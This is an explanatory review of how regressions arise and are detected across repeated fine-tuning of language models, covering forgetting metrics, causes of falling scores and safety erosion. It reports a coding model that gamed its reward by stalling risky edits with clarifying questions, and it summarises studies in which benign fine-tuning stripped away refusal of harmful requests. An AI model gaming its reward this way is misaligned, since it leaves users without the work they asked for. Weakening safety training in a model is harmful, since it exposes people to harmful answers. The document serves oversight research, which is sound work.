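# Detecting performance regressions early in repeated fine-tuning, and what early warning gives human overseers

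## What counts as a performance regression in repeated fine-tuning?

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set most of them in pretraining, when the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data so that it follows instructions, writes better code or learns facts about a specialist field. Fine-tuning changes weights that also support other abilities, so a model can get better at the trained task and worse at something nobody was testing. Developers run this risk each time they fine-tune the model again.

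A performance regression is a real drop in a model's performance on a task relative to a specified earlier version. Overseers can respond by stopping the training, changing it, or rolling back to an earlier version. To do any of these, they need to have agreed on what counts as a regression and to notice it in time.

### Rounds, checkpoints and the two kinds of training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example questions with the answers they want, and each training step adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A program, a second model or a human user then scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The model is therefore free to find any way to get a high score, including ways the developers never intended.

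A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. A round is one complete fine-tuning run that starts from the model the previous run produced; some papers call this a "campaign", "generation" or "iteration".

One reason to repeat fine-tuning is to update a product. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours, which can run several times a day. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user sessions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, runs tests to rule out "significant regressions", and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good.

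Academic work on continual learning more often studies a sequence of new tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained small image classifiers on 20 tasks in a row, in one case recognising handwritten digits rotated by a different angle for each task. In the remaining setting, self-training, a model supplies its own training data. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision and reuses the outputs of earlier rounds in later updates. A fault introduced in one round can therefore enter the next round's training data.

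### The table of scores

Suppose a developer tests every version of a model on the same tasks and records the scores in a table, where R(t, j) is the score on task j after round t. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed such a table because most earlier work on task sequences reported only the average over all tasks. In the invented figures below, round 1 trains the model on task A, round 2 on task B, and round 3 on task C.

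| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62 | 55 | 60 | 59 |
| After round 1 | 80 | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| After round 2 | 77 | 75 | 57 | 69.7 |
| After round 3 | 70 | 71 | 78 | 73 |

The average rises in every round, from 59 to 73, while Task A drops from 80 to 70. This is a hidden regression, meaning that performance on one task falls while the average, or the score that the training optimises, rises. Something similar happened to Composer, a model whose reward depended partly on its edits to users' code. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. The rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

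Two formulas condense the table into a measure of such losses. Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined, compares each task's final score with its score straight after its own round. For T rounds that each train one task,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\bigl(R(T,j)-R(j,j)\bigr)$$

Task A contributes 70 − 80 = −10 and task B contributes 71 − 75 = −4, so backward transfer, their average, is −7. The calculation excludes task C because no later round could have damaged it. A positive value would mean that later training had helped the earlier tasks.

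Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, preferred to start from the best score a task had reached in any earlier round. Their forgetting measure is

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Bigl(\max_{1\le t\le T-1}R(t,j)-R(T,j)\Bigr)$$

In the example this gives (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, the same size as backward transfer with the sign reversed, because scores on tasks A and B both peaked right after their own rounds. The two measures differ when a task keeps improving after its own round. Chaudhry and colleagues give the case of a first task with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four rounds. Forgetting is 0.3, while backward transfer shows a loss of only 0.2 because it leaves out the improvement in round 2. For a released product the larger figure is probably better, since users may have had the 0.8 version, although the highest of several noisy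 scores is always partly luck.

Neither measure counts task C's drop from 60 to 57 before its own fine-tuning round. This omission matters more for language models than for the image classifiers of 2017, because most of a language model's abilities never get a round of their own. To protect those abilities, an overseer has to keep the scores from before training and compare later scores against them. Whether a task has regressed still depends on the baseline, the earlier version chosen for the comparison. Task A, for example, is 10 points below its best score but 8 points above its starting score.

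A developer can also test checkpoints in the middle of a round. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that the table can have more rows than there are tasks. Each checkpoint tested adds a row, and each column then becomes a learning curve.

Averages also hide losses within a single task. If a model loses ten test items out of a hundred and gains ten others, its score stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that averaging is the wrong way to measure knowledge, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count flips, the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and tally losses and gains separately. *CapTrack* (2026) breaks scores down by component of a skill. When models got worse at citing sources after fine-tuning, the decline was mostly in whether they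 cited the right source. They still cited about as often as before, and in the correct form.

### Four causes of a falling score

A lower evaluation score can mean that the model has lost an ability, that it still has the ability but no longer shows it, that it formats its answers differently, or that the testing or serving software has a fault. These causes need different fixes. For example, rolling back to an earlier model won't repair a broken answer parser.

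Lost ability and hidden ability are the hardest pair to tell apart. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested for the difference in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were lost, they took checkpoints from this stage, briefly retrained each one on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Retraining on one person's birthday cannot teach a model another person's, so a high score on the held-out half means that those facts were still in the weights. The score was close to 100% for the checkpoint at 150 steps and 96% for the final one. On this evidence,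 nearly all of the drop in accuracy was hidden ability, and about four points were real loss.

In a safety example from the same paper, training on ten examples took the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open chat model, from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. The recovery is weaker evidence that any of the original safety behavior had survived, because refusing is a general habit that a model might learn from scratch from ten examples.

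Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which a lost ability partly came back on its own. They also used invented biographies. When the answers to the new facts resembled the answers to only one group of old facts, recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then declined slowly without recovering. They think early training pushes the internal representations of all the old facts in one shared direction, which hides the facts but leaves the differences between them almost intact, and that later training reverses this shift. They attribute the lasting decline to smaller changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse in a Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) trained on synthetic data. *Two Timescales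 of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise describes output that changes quickly while the underlying representations change slowly.

A single accuracy measurement isn't enough to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or just can't access it. Harmon and colleagues give this caveat about their own counts of lost items. The distinction doesn't help a user who needs the answer now, but it matters to the people repairing the model, because a short retraining may be enough to recover an ability that is only inaccessible. However, the clean demonstrations use synthetic facts, and it is unclear how far the proportions carry over to large commercial models.

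Changes in answer format can cause very large drops in performance. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes a model that, after 500 steps of training on a true-or-false task, answered "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) classes this kind of over-specialisation as a form of forgetting that sets in early and may leave deeper knowledge intact.

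The size of a measured regression can depend heavily on how the test scores answers. *InstructReplay* (2026) applied standard fine-tuning to three models, each on 9,600 short questions and answers. Scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer then fell by 35 points on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored from the probabilities the model gave each option, no result moved by more than three points. The benchmarks test different things, so scoring may not explain the whole difference, but on BIG-Bench Hard, one of the four, the share of answers that the parser could not extract rose from 6% to 45%.

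Changes in answer format can also produce apparent gains. The scorer for MATH, a set of competition problems, looks for the final answer inside a box. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) compares two versions of a model that differ by about 35 points on MATH. From the earlier version to the later one, the share of answers in a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. In the paper's breakdown, boxing accounts for about 95% of the gain. Nobody regraded the earlier version's unboxed answers, so it is unknown whether they were correct.

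Asking the same questions in another format is an easy way to check whether an apparent regression comes from the answer format, but no format is neutral for every task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found a commonsense deficit of 3.0 points, which appeared in all 12 of its fine-tuned variants. When the models had to answer the same 300 items with a single letter, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points, and the paper withdraws the original claim. The letter-only prompt was useless for logic questions, however, because it pushed the original model below random guessing. A change in answer format can also be a real regression. If a downstream program can only read answers in a set form, a model that stops using that form has become worse at its job.

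Faults in the scoring software can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic puzzles, compared answers with the key by position, so one missing line could lose all the points for a row. Better parsing raised one Claude Opus result from 61.0 to 75.1 with no change to the model. Repairing the scorer in the low-resource study also eliminated an effect of 29.8 points, at 18 sigma. Statistical tests don't guard against these faults, because a faulty scorer can make the same error every time.

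Faults in the infrastructure that serves a model can also make its answers worse, even when the model itself is sound. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poorer answers from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of input, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

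### When a fall is an accepted price

Some real regressions are deliberate, or at least tolerable. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning substantially improved the trained skills but lowered scores for general capabilities, such as following instructions, by an average of 33.2 points. A company that wants a model for one narrow job might accept that trade-off. It would be a bad trade-off for a general assistant, and often for the narrow job too, because a single request can need both kinds of ability, such as a correct solution to a maths problem written only in lowercase letters. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a model loses elsewhere when developers train it on human preferences.

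Strong protection of old tasks reduces forgetting but tends to increase what Chaudhry and colleagues call intransigence, the failure to learn something new. They measure it as the gap between the model's score on the newest task and that of a reference model trained on all the data at once. This trade-off is not inevitable. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a model on new tasks under the constraint that its error on stored examples from earlier tasks not rise above the level at the end of the previous task. On the rotated digits, the constrained network reached an average accuracy of 0.86 with backward transfer of +0.05, compared with 0.53 and −0.08 for an ordinary network. These were tiny networks, and the method needs examples of every old task.

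A protected task applies the same idea to test scores. The current round does not train it, and its performance must not fall below a set limit. In the three-task example, suppose the developers had protected each task after its own round and allowed it to fall at most 5 points below its best score. Round 2 would have passed, because task A was down 3 points. Round 3 would have failed, because task A was down 10, even though task B was down only 4. If the developers had only required each task to stay above its score from before training, all three would have passed and the model would have shipped.

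Either rule could be right for some product. But if people choose between them after round 3, they may pick the one that lets them keep the 21-point gain on task C, and defend it by saying, truthfully, that task A is 8 points better than it was at the start. The team therefore has to write down, before training begins, how large a drop it will allow and which version it will measure the drop from. The allowed drop has to be larger than the noise in the test.

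## How common are regressions, and which abilities do they affect?

Almost every fine-tuned model gets something wrong that its predecessor got right. The broadest evidence comes from Harmon and colleagues, who used 12 public benchmarks to compare widely used open models with the versions they were trained from. Across the 31 pairs in their result tables, the share of questions lost ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%. In 17 of those pairs, the model gained more questions than it lost, so anyone looking only at the average would have seen an improvement.

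### Counting losses and gains separately

A loss is a flip from right to wrong. For N questions, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the share lost is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1 \wedge a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}$$

and the share gained swaps the 1 and the 0. The change in accuracy is gains minus losses. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, moved Llama 3.1 8B from 54.5% to 55.1% after a correction for guessing. That is a rise of 0.6 points, but the model had lost 10.8% of the questions and gained 11.4%.

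The correction is needed because most of these tests are multiple choice, and a lucky guess that later turns into a wrong answer looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones, so the share of lucky answers is the error rate divided by k − 1. They estimate the losses due to chance as

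$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\bigr)$$

and subtract this from F. If accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80% to 70% with no gains, the chance term is (0.20 / 3) × 0.30, or 2 points, and ten lost points become eight. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

This correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. If it retakes the test without further training and guesses afresh, it will miss about 7.5 of those 10. The formula subtracts only 3, because it treats a lucky guess as no more likely to be wrong next time than any other correct answer. The remaining 4.5 points would count as forgetting, even though the model had not changed.

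One of the 31 pairs gives a rough idea of the size of this error. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, seems to have barely changed in training, since it made negligible gains even on the maths tests it was trained for. It still lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Weaker models guess more often, so this error is likely to be larger for them, and a loss of two or three points in this data is not firm evidence of a regression.

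The losses vary a good deal by training stage. In the table below, each group of abilities counts equally towards a model's percentage.

| Training stage | Pairs | Questions lost (%) | Questions gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | 5 | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
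| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Further pretraining on a specialist subject was the only stage at which every model lost more than it gained. Reasoning training on small datasets had the mildest effects. With large datasets, results varied widely, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained them, though models trained on a broad mix of subjects tended to do better than those trained on a narrow one. OpenMath2, a maths model with 8 billion parameters, got more than half of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly wrong (28.8% of all questions, out of the predecessor's 54.5%).

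Larger models generally lost less. Among the s1.1 models, which were trained on the same small reasoning dataset, losses fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luo and colleagues that found losses increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters, so greater size does not reliably protect small models.

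Maths and logic gained most, and what the paper calls culture and knowledge lost most. The version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.3% of the maths questions and gained 35.0%. On culture it lost 29.0% and gained 2.8%, but the culture figures come from only two small tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The researchers also grouped tests by their patterns of loss and gain, which makes the differences between groups look clearer than they would have if the groups had been fixed beforehand.

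Some of the largest losses are partly due to format. Two code-reasoning models lost 17.7% and 14.9%, but in individual answers they often buried the answer inside Python code or refused to give a letter when the options were numbers. Models given further pretraining on code also appeared to forget a great deal when given only the question, but much less when the prompt included worked examples of the expected format. Harmon and colleagues conclude that ordinary post-training does less damage than the literature on continual learning had suggested. Their data supports this for most of the models, but clearly not for the narrow maths and code models.

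### Losses outside the headline score

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model's output has become worse in ways that nobody scores. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested for such losses in code. It compared two open models of about 7 billion parameters, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, each with a popular variant fine-tuned on exercises in the programming language Kotlin. All four models wrote Python, attempting every task ten times. The tasks came from HumanEval+, which has 164 algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 more practical ones. Unit tests checked whether the programs worked, and automatic code-analysis tools checked for other faults.

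The table gives the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points, so a plus sign means more faults.

| Fault | CodeLlama, HumanEval+ | CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program fails its tests | −1.95 | −3.41 | −14.94 | −9.32 |
| Syntax error | +12.93 | +0.69 | +1.04 | +3.44 |
| Missing import or declaration | +1.89 | −3.38 | −1.16 | −1.65 |
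| Unnecessary "else" | −16.22 | −1.90 | −7.87 | −0.10 |
| Duplicated comment | −4.51 | −10.16 | −2.44 | −0.39 |

In all four comparisons, the fine-tuned model solved more tasks but also made more syntax errors. A team that tracked only the pass rate would have approved all four updates. The much-quoted 12.93-point rise in syntax errors, about 21 tasks out of 164, is the outlier. The other three rises are between 0.69 and 3.44 points.

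The fine-tuned models also wrote faster programs for some tasks and slower ones for others. On BigCodeBench, the fine-tuned CodeLlama wrote significantly slower programs for 11.93% of tasks and significantly faster ones for 9.74%. On HumanEval+, the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder wrote faster programs for 46.34% of tasks and slower ones for 0.61%.

Abbassi and colleagues suggest that Kotlin's syntax interfered with the models' Python. That is plausible, but they had no comparison model trained on a similar amount of Python, so something else about these two variants might be the cause. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the CodeLlama pair on HumanEval+ in place of the unit tests. Its judgments showed a 3.01-point loss of correctness, whereas the tests had shown a 1.95-point gain. GPT-4o-mini caught only 40% of the faulty programs and sometimes missed syntax errors.

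Whether a model update raises or lowers scores can depend on the test. When Abbassi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo with its successor GPT-4o, correctness rose by 4.15 points on HumanEval+ but fell by 12.19 points on BigCodeBench. Missing imports and declarations became 51.64 points more common on BigCodeBench.

*Piccolo* (2026) reports both gains and losses during the development of one model family. Piccolo models choose among listed answers, and AI agents did much of the work to improve them over about 600 experimental runs. In one experiment, the team changed only the input layout, without changing the weights. Scores rose by 1.14 points on a general text test but fell by 3.00 on DataJevBench, which tests decisions about data processing. Users would experience that drop as a regression, but comparing checkpoints would not reveal it.

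In another experiment the team trained a model on a fixed pool of data for about a million example exposures. The data-processing score rose by 0.60 points, the text score fell by 1.29 and the score on decisions in agent software fell by 1.69. These changes are too small to support the paper's claim that the two falls are significant and prove that more training on fixed data harms generalisation. The gain is three of the 500 questions in DataJevBench, the larger loss is about five of the 295 tasks in the agent test, and the paper gives no error bars. The 3.00-point fall after the layout change is 15 questions, which is better evidence but still a single comparison.

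After one run that added retrieved examples, the score on arts questions fell from 55.19 to 52.66. The agents traced the training questions and found that only 3.1% were about the arts. They went back to the earlier model and tried two new training mixtures. The one with added arts material scored 0.70 points higher on arts than the one without, but it remained below the original score.

Most of this evidence compares one "before" with one "after", which can show that a model lost an ability but not when during training it did. *Piccolo* includes one slightly longer series, on 341 fixed questions. Over an earlier stretch of training, the training measure, which is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answers, narrowed from 2.19 to 0.66, and the model got 78 more questions right. Over a later stretch, the gap narrowed again, to 0.64, but the model got 13 fewer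 right. Two intervals are too few to show when the decline began.

### Safety behaviour can disappear after ordinary fine-tuning

Models' trained refusal of harmful requests seems to be unusually fragile. Researchers measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) started from safety-trained models with a rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and fine-tuned all their weights on 100 samples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. The researchers suspected that some samples do more damage because they push the weights against the direction of the safety training. Choosing the 100 samples that conflicted least with that direction reduced the harm compared with a random 100, but the attack success rate still rose above 52% in every condition.

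Removing dangerous material from the training data is therefore not enough. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can't catch these samples, because they contain nothing toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that tried to identify which harmless examples do the most damage. The worst were lists, bullet points and mathematical formats, which few developers would consider a safety risk.

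The effect appears with quite different training tasks. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Attacks succeeded more often after this training, and more often still when the data also contained harmful samples. *SPQR* (2025) describes the loss of safety as silent. In many of its experiments, harmful behaviour returned even though the fine-tuned models followed prompts at least as well as before and the perceptual quality of their output held up.

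These results seem to conflict with those of Harmon and colleagues, who found little forgetting after training on small datasets and no particular weakness on safety questions. After training, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model newly failed 7.5% of the safety questions and newly passed 9.4%. But those were multiple-choice questions about morality, truthfulness and safety, and a model can choose the right answers on such a test yet still comply with a harmful request. Refusal therefore needs a separate test after every round of fine-tuning, even rounds with very little data. It is unknown how often commercial fine-tuning weakens refusal, because the experiments were designed to cause that loss, mostly in small open models.

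### Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made the most careful case that it does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained one set of models with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

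A fine-tuning method can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a fair comparison has to measure forgetting at the same level of learning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, kept those with the best trade-offs between new skill and retained skill. As the new skill improved, scores on earlier tasks stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss on earlier tasks.

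Their explanation rests on how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over questions x from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The value is zero if both models give every answer y the same probability. It grows as the new model stops giving answers that the old one would have given. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it mostly strengthens correct answers that the model already gives fairly often. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers from another source, however different they are from its own.

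In one experiment, a tiny image classifier first learned to recognise both digits and clothing, then practised only on saying whether a digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method was used. In the language models tested, the figure was 71%.

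In the decisive test, Shenfeld and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning better labels by calculating the set of fully correct labels closest to the small network's existing answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that forgetting depended on which answers the model learned from.

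Other researchers dispute parts of the explanation. Lai and colleagues, working at the same time, credited reinforcement learning's advantage to the fact that it also pushes a model away from its wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without such negative examples and found that the advantage came from learning from the model's own answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) used the same Qwen model on science questions and again found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities, but learned the new task more slowly. It also reports that KL divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting, and that damage to the model's internal circuits may be part of the explanation. Because both studies used the same small model, their agreement is weak evidence about other model families.

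*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts more weight on how well the model matches its teacher. Its supervised models were trained on answers written by Qwen3-32B. A smaller Qwen3 model forgot much less after this training than Google's Gemma 3, presumably because the answers were closer to its own output. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that was not part of the training, the supervised Qwen3 model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews other work where supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when its examples resembled the model's own output.

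Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two methods and reported them together. Their finished models differ in data, starting point and amount of training, which could easily hide a difference between methods. INTELLECT-2, trained by reinforcement learning, lost only 1.3%, but it had learned very little. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which also went through reinforcement learning, lost 21.4%, partly because it followed prompts poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The controlled comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is better evidence on the narrower question of which method causes less forgetting at equal skill.

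Reinforcement learning still needs regression tests. *TSRL* (2026), which trains AI agents with a mixture of both methods, treats forgetting as a practical problem in pipelines built on reinforcement learning. A simple reward for correct answers is also less likely to produce failures like the drop in editing in Cursor's Composer.

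## When do regressions begin, and do they grow from round to round?

A regression can occur mostly at the very start of a round, build up slowly over many rounds, or begin after a period of rising scores. The timing affects how often a team has to test and how hard the regression is to repair.

### Sharp drops at the start of a round

In the invented-biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy on the old questions collapsed in the first 150 of 62,500 steps, or 0.24% of the run. It then edged back up to 20%. A team that tested only the finished checkpoint would have seen that 20% and could not have told an early collapse from a steady decline.

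Zheng and colleagues also mapped how errors on old and new questions changed as the weights moved. At the start of training on the new task, the weight changes that reduced errors on the new questions increased errors on the old ones. After about 150 steps, the weights began moving in a different direction, which did much less harm to the old questions. The bottom layers, nearest the input, contributed heavily to the early damage. Keeping them fixed raised accuracy after sequential training from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried that didn't use stored old data reached at most 22%.

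Palit and colleagues offer an explanation for the speed, using a simplified memory model in which each fact's representation has one part shared with all other facts and one part of its own. When n new facts enter training together, the error they have in common affects every fact, old or new, with weight α, the strength of the shared part. The error specific to one new fact affects that fact's own representation with a weight of only 1/n. With α = 0.5 and 1,000 new facts, the common error has 500 times the effect of a specific error of the same size. The old facts therefore shift together well before the model has learned the new ones individually.

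Different training data can prevent the sharp drop. When the new answers resembled those of both groups of old facts, the common push largely cancelled out, and recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily. In the runs that did collapse, recovery began once the model had learned the new facts, regardless of how many steps that took. A testing schedule that catches the low point in one round may therefore miss it in the next.

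### Behaviour changes before the underlying information does

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* tracks a model's output and its internal information separately through very long fine-tuning runs. The main experiment used an artificial language whose rules are fully known. A sentence starts as one symbol, which a rule expands into two. Each of those expands again, giving 16 tokens after four levels. In the main version, every symbol had six equally likely expansions, which work like synonyms. The researchers trained small Transformers with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps, then fine-tuned them for up to 10 million steps on sentences that used only three of the six expansions. Fine-tuning introduced no new rules and did not explicitly penalize using the deleted ones.

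The researchers measured behaviour by counting how often the model's own sentences used a deleted rule. They measured the information inside the model by swapping part of a sentence for a deleted synonym and checking whether the internal representation stayed the same. Early in the run, deleted rules fell from half of the rules the model used to almost none. The representations stayed nearly unchanged for orders of magnitude more steps before they began to deteriorate. In between, the model could still interpret deleted rules in a prompt and continue the sentence correctly, although it almost never produced them itself. Four runs with different random starting points gave the same results, as did runs with larger grammars.

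Rules near the bottom of the tree disappeared from the output first. If k is the number of expansions kept for each symbol, the time for rules at level ℓ to disappear follows

$$t_\ell \propto k^{\ell/2}$$

With three expansions kept, the top level takes about 5.2 times (3^1.5) as long as the bottom level. Higher-level rules have a weaker statistical link to individual tokens, so each training step gives a weaker signal to change them. The researchers' argument is rigorous only for the bottom level, and they leave open why the formula also fits the other levels.

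The slow loss of information has a different cause. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If training keeps pushing a weight the same way, the weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to travel a distance d is therefore

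$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third should delay a change threefold if steady pushes cause it and ninefold if random pushes do. In runs at three learning rates, the timing of changes in behaviour fit steady pushes, while the loss of internal information fit random ones. The researchers then removed the training pressure against tokens that the model had already suppressed. The internal information still decayed on the same schedule, which is good evidence that random drift caused the decay.

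Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed the drift, and a strong enough pull preserved the information for the whole run. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights towards zero, could make the information disappear sooner. Neither setting changed how quickly the deleted rules vanished from the output, so output tests during that early phase would not have revealed these effects.

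The same study repeats the experiment with real text. A 34-million-parameter model was trained on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then on English alone for 100,000 steps. It stopped writing French before step 100 of the English-only training, but its internal ability to distinguish a coherent French sentence from a shuffled one declined only after about step 100. The researchers then trained saved checkpoints on mixed text again. The checkpoint from step 100 recovered French almost immediately, while those from step 1,000 onwards relearned it much more slowly, at nearly the pace of a model that had never seen French.

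A test of French output would have shown almost no French at either step 100 or step 1,000, although the repair was easy at step 100 and hard at step 1,000. How long the model has trained since the drop is a better guide than the score to how hard the repair will be, and a team has to test early and often to know it. Rollback works at any point if the team has kept the old checkpoint, but it discards everything useful the model has learned since.

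Retraining also became harder before the internal information had decayed. In the artificial language, the model needed more steps to relearn deleted rules as fine-tuning continued, because it was assigning those rules less and less probability. Until the slow decay set in, it still relearned most levels faster than an untrained model could learn them. From the latest checkpoint, three of the four levels took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. This test used a single run.

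The length of the recoverable period varies. Zheng and colleagues could still recover 96% of old facts after 62,500 steps, while most of the advantage in relearning French was gone by step 1,000. The learning rate may account for much of this difference. Zheng and colleagues started at 0.000005, a twelfth of the rate in the French experiment. If random drift works the same way in both models, their whole run caused about as much drift as 62,500 / 12², or roughly 430, steps of the French experiment. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

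All the models with clear results were tiny. When the researchers fine-tuned code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use one formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases. The main experiments also narrowed what the model had learned without teaching it anything new, whereas most commercial fine-tuning does both.

Drift could still matter when each round is short, because it could continue from one round to the next. Under the square-root rule, ten equal rounds would move the weights about 3.2 times as far as one. An ability could then seem equally suppressed after every round while becoming steadily harder to restore. None of these experiments tested this across separate rounds.

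### What a second round does to the first

Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, trained Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then on Alpaca's general instructions. They also tried the reverse order. In both orders, they made five passes through each task's data and used none of the first task's data in the second round. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, trained Llama-3-8B first on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and then on either WikiQA, a question-answering set, or Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Both teams updated all the weights.

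| First task | Second task | Change on the first task (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Alpaca | −24.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Alpaca | GSM8K | −16.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| RTE | WikiQA | −23.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| RTE | Winogrande | −17.4 | Huang and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues' figures are averages of three runs, with both tasks rescaled to 100 points. The second task improved by 13.4 points in one order and 20.2 in the other, so in the first order the model lost more than it gained. Their own method, which freezes the 1% of weights that changed most for each task, cut the losses to 5.7 and 4.8 points and kept most of the gains.

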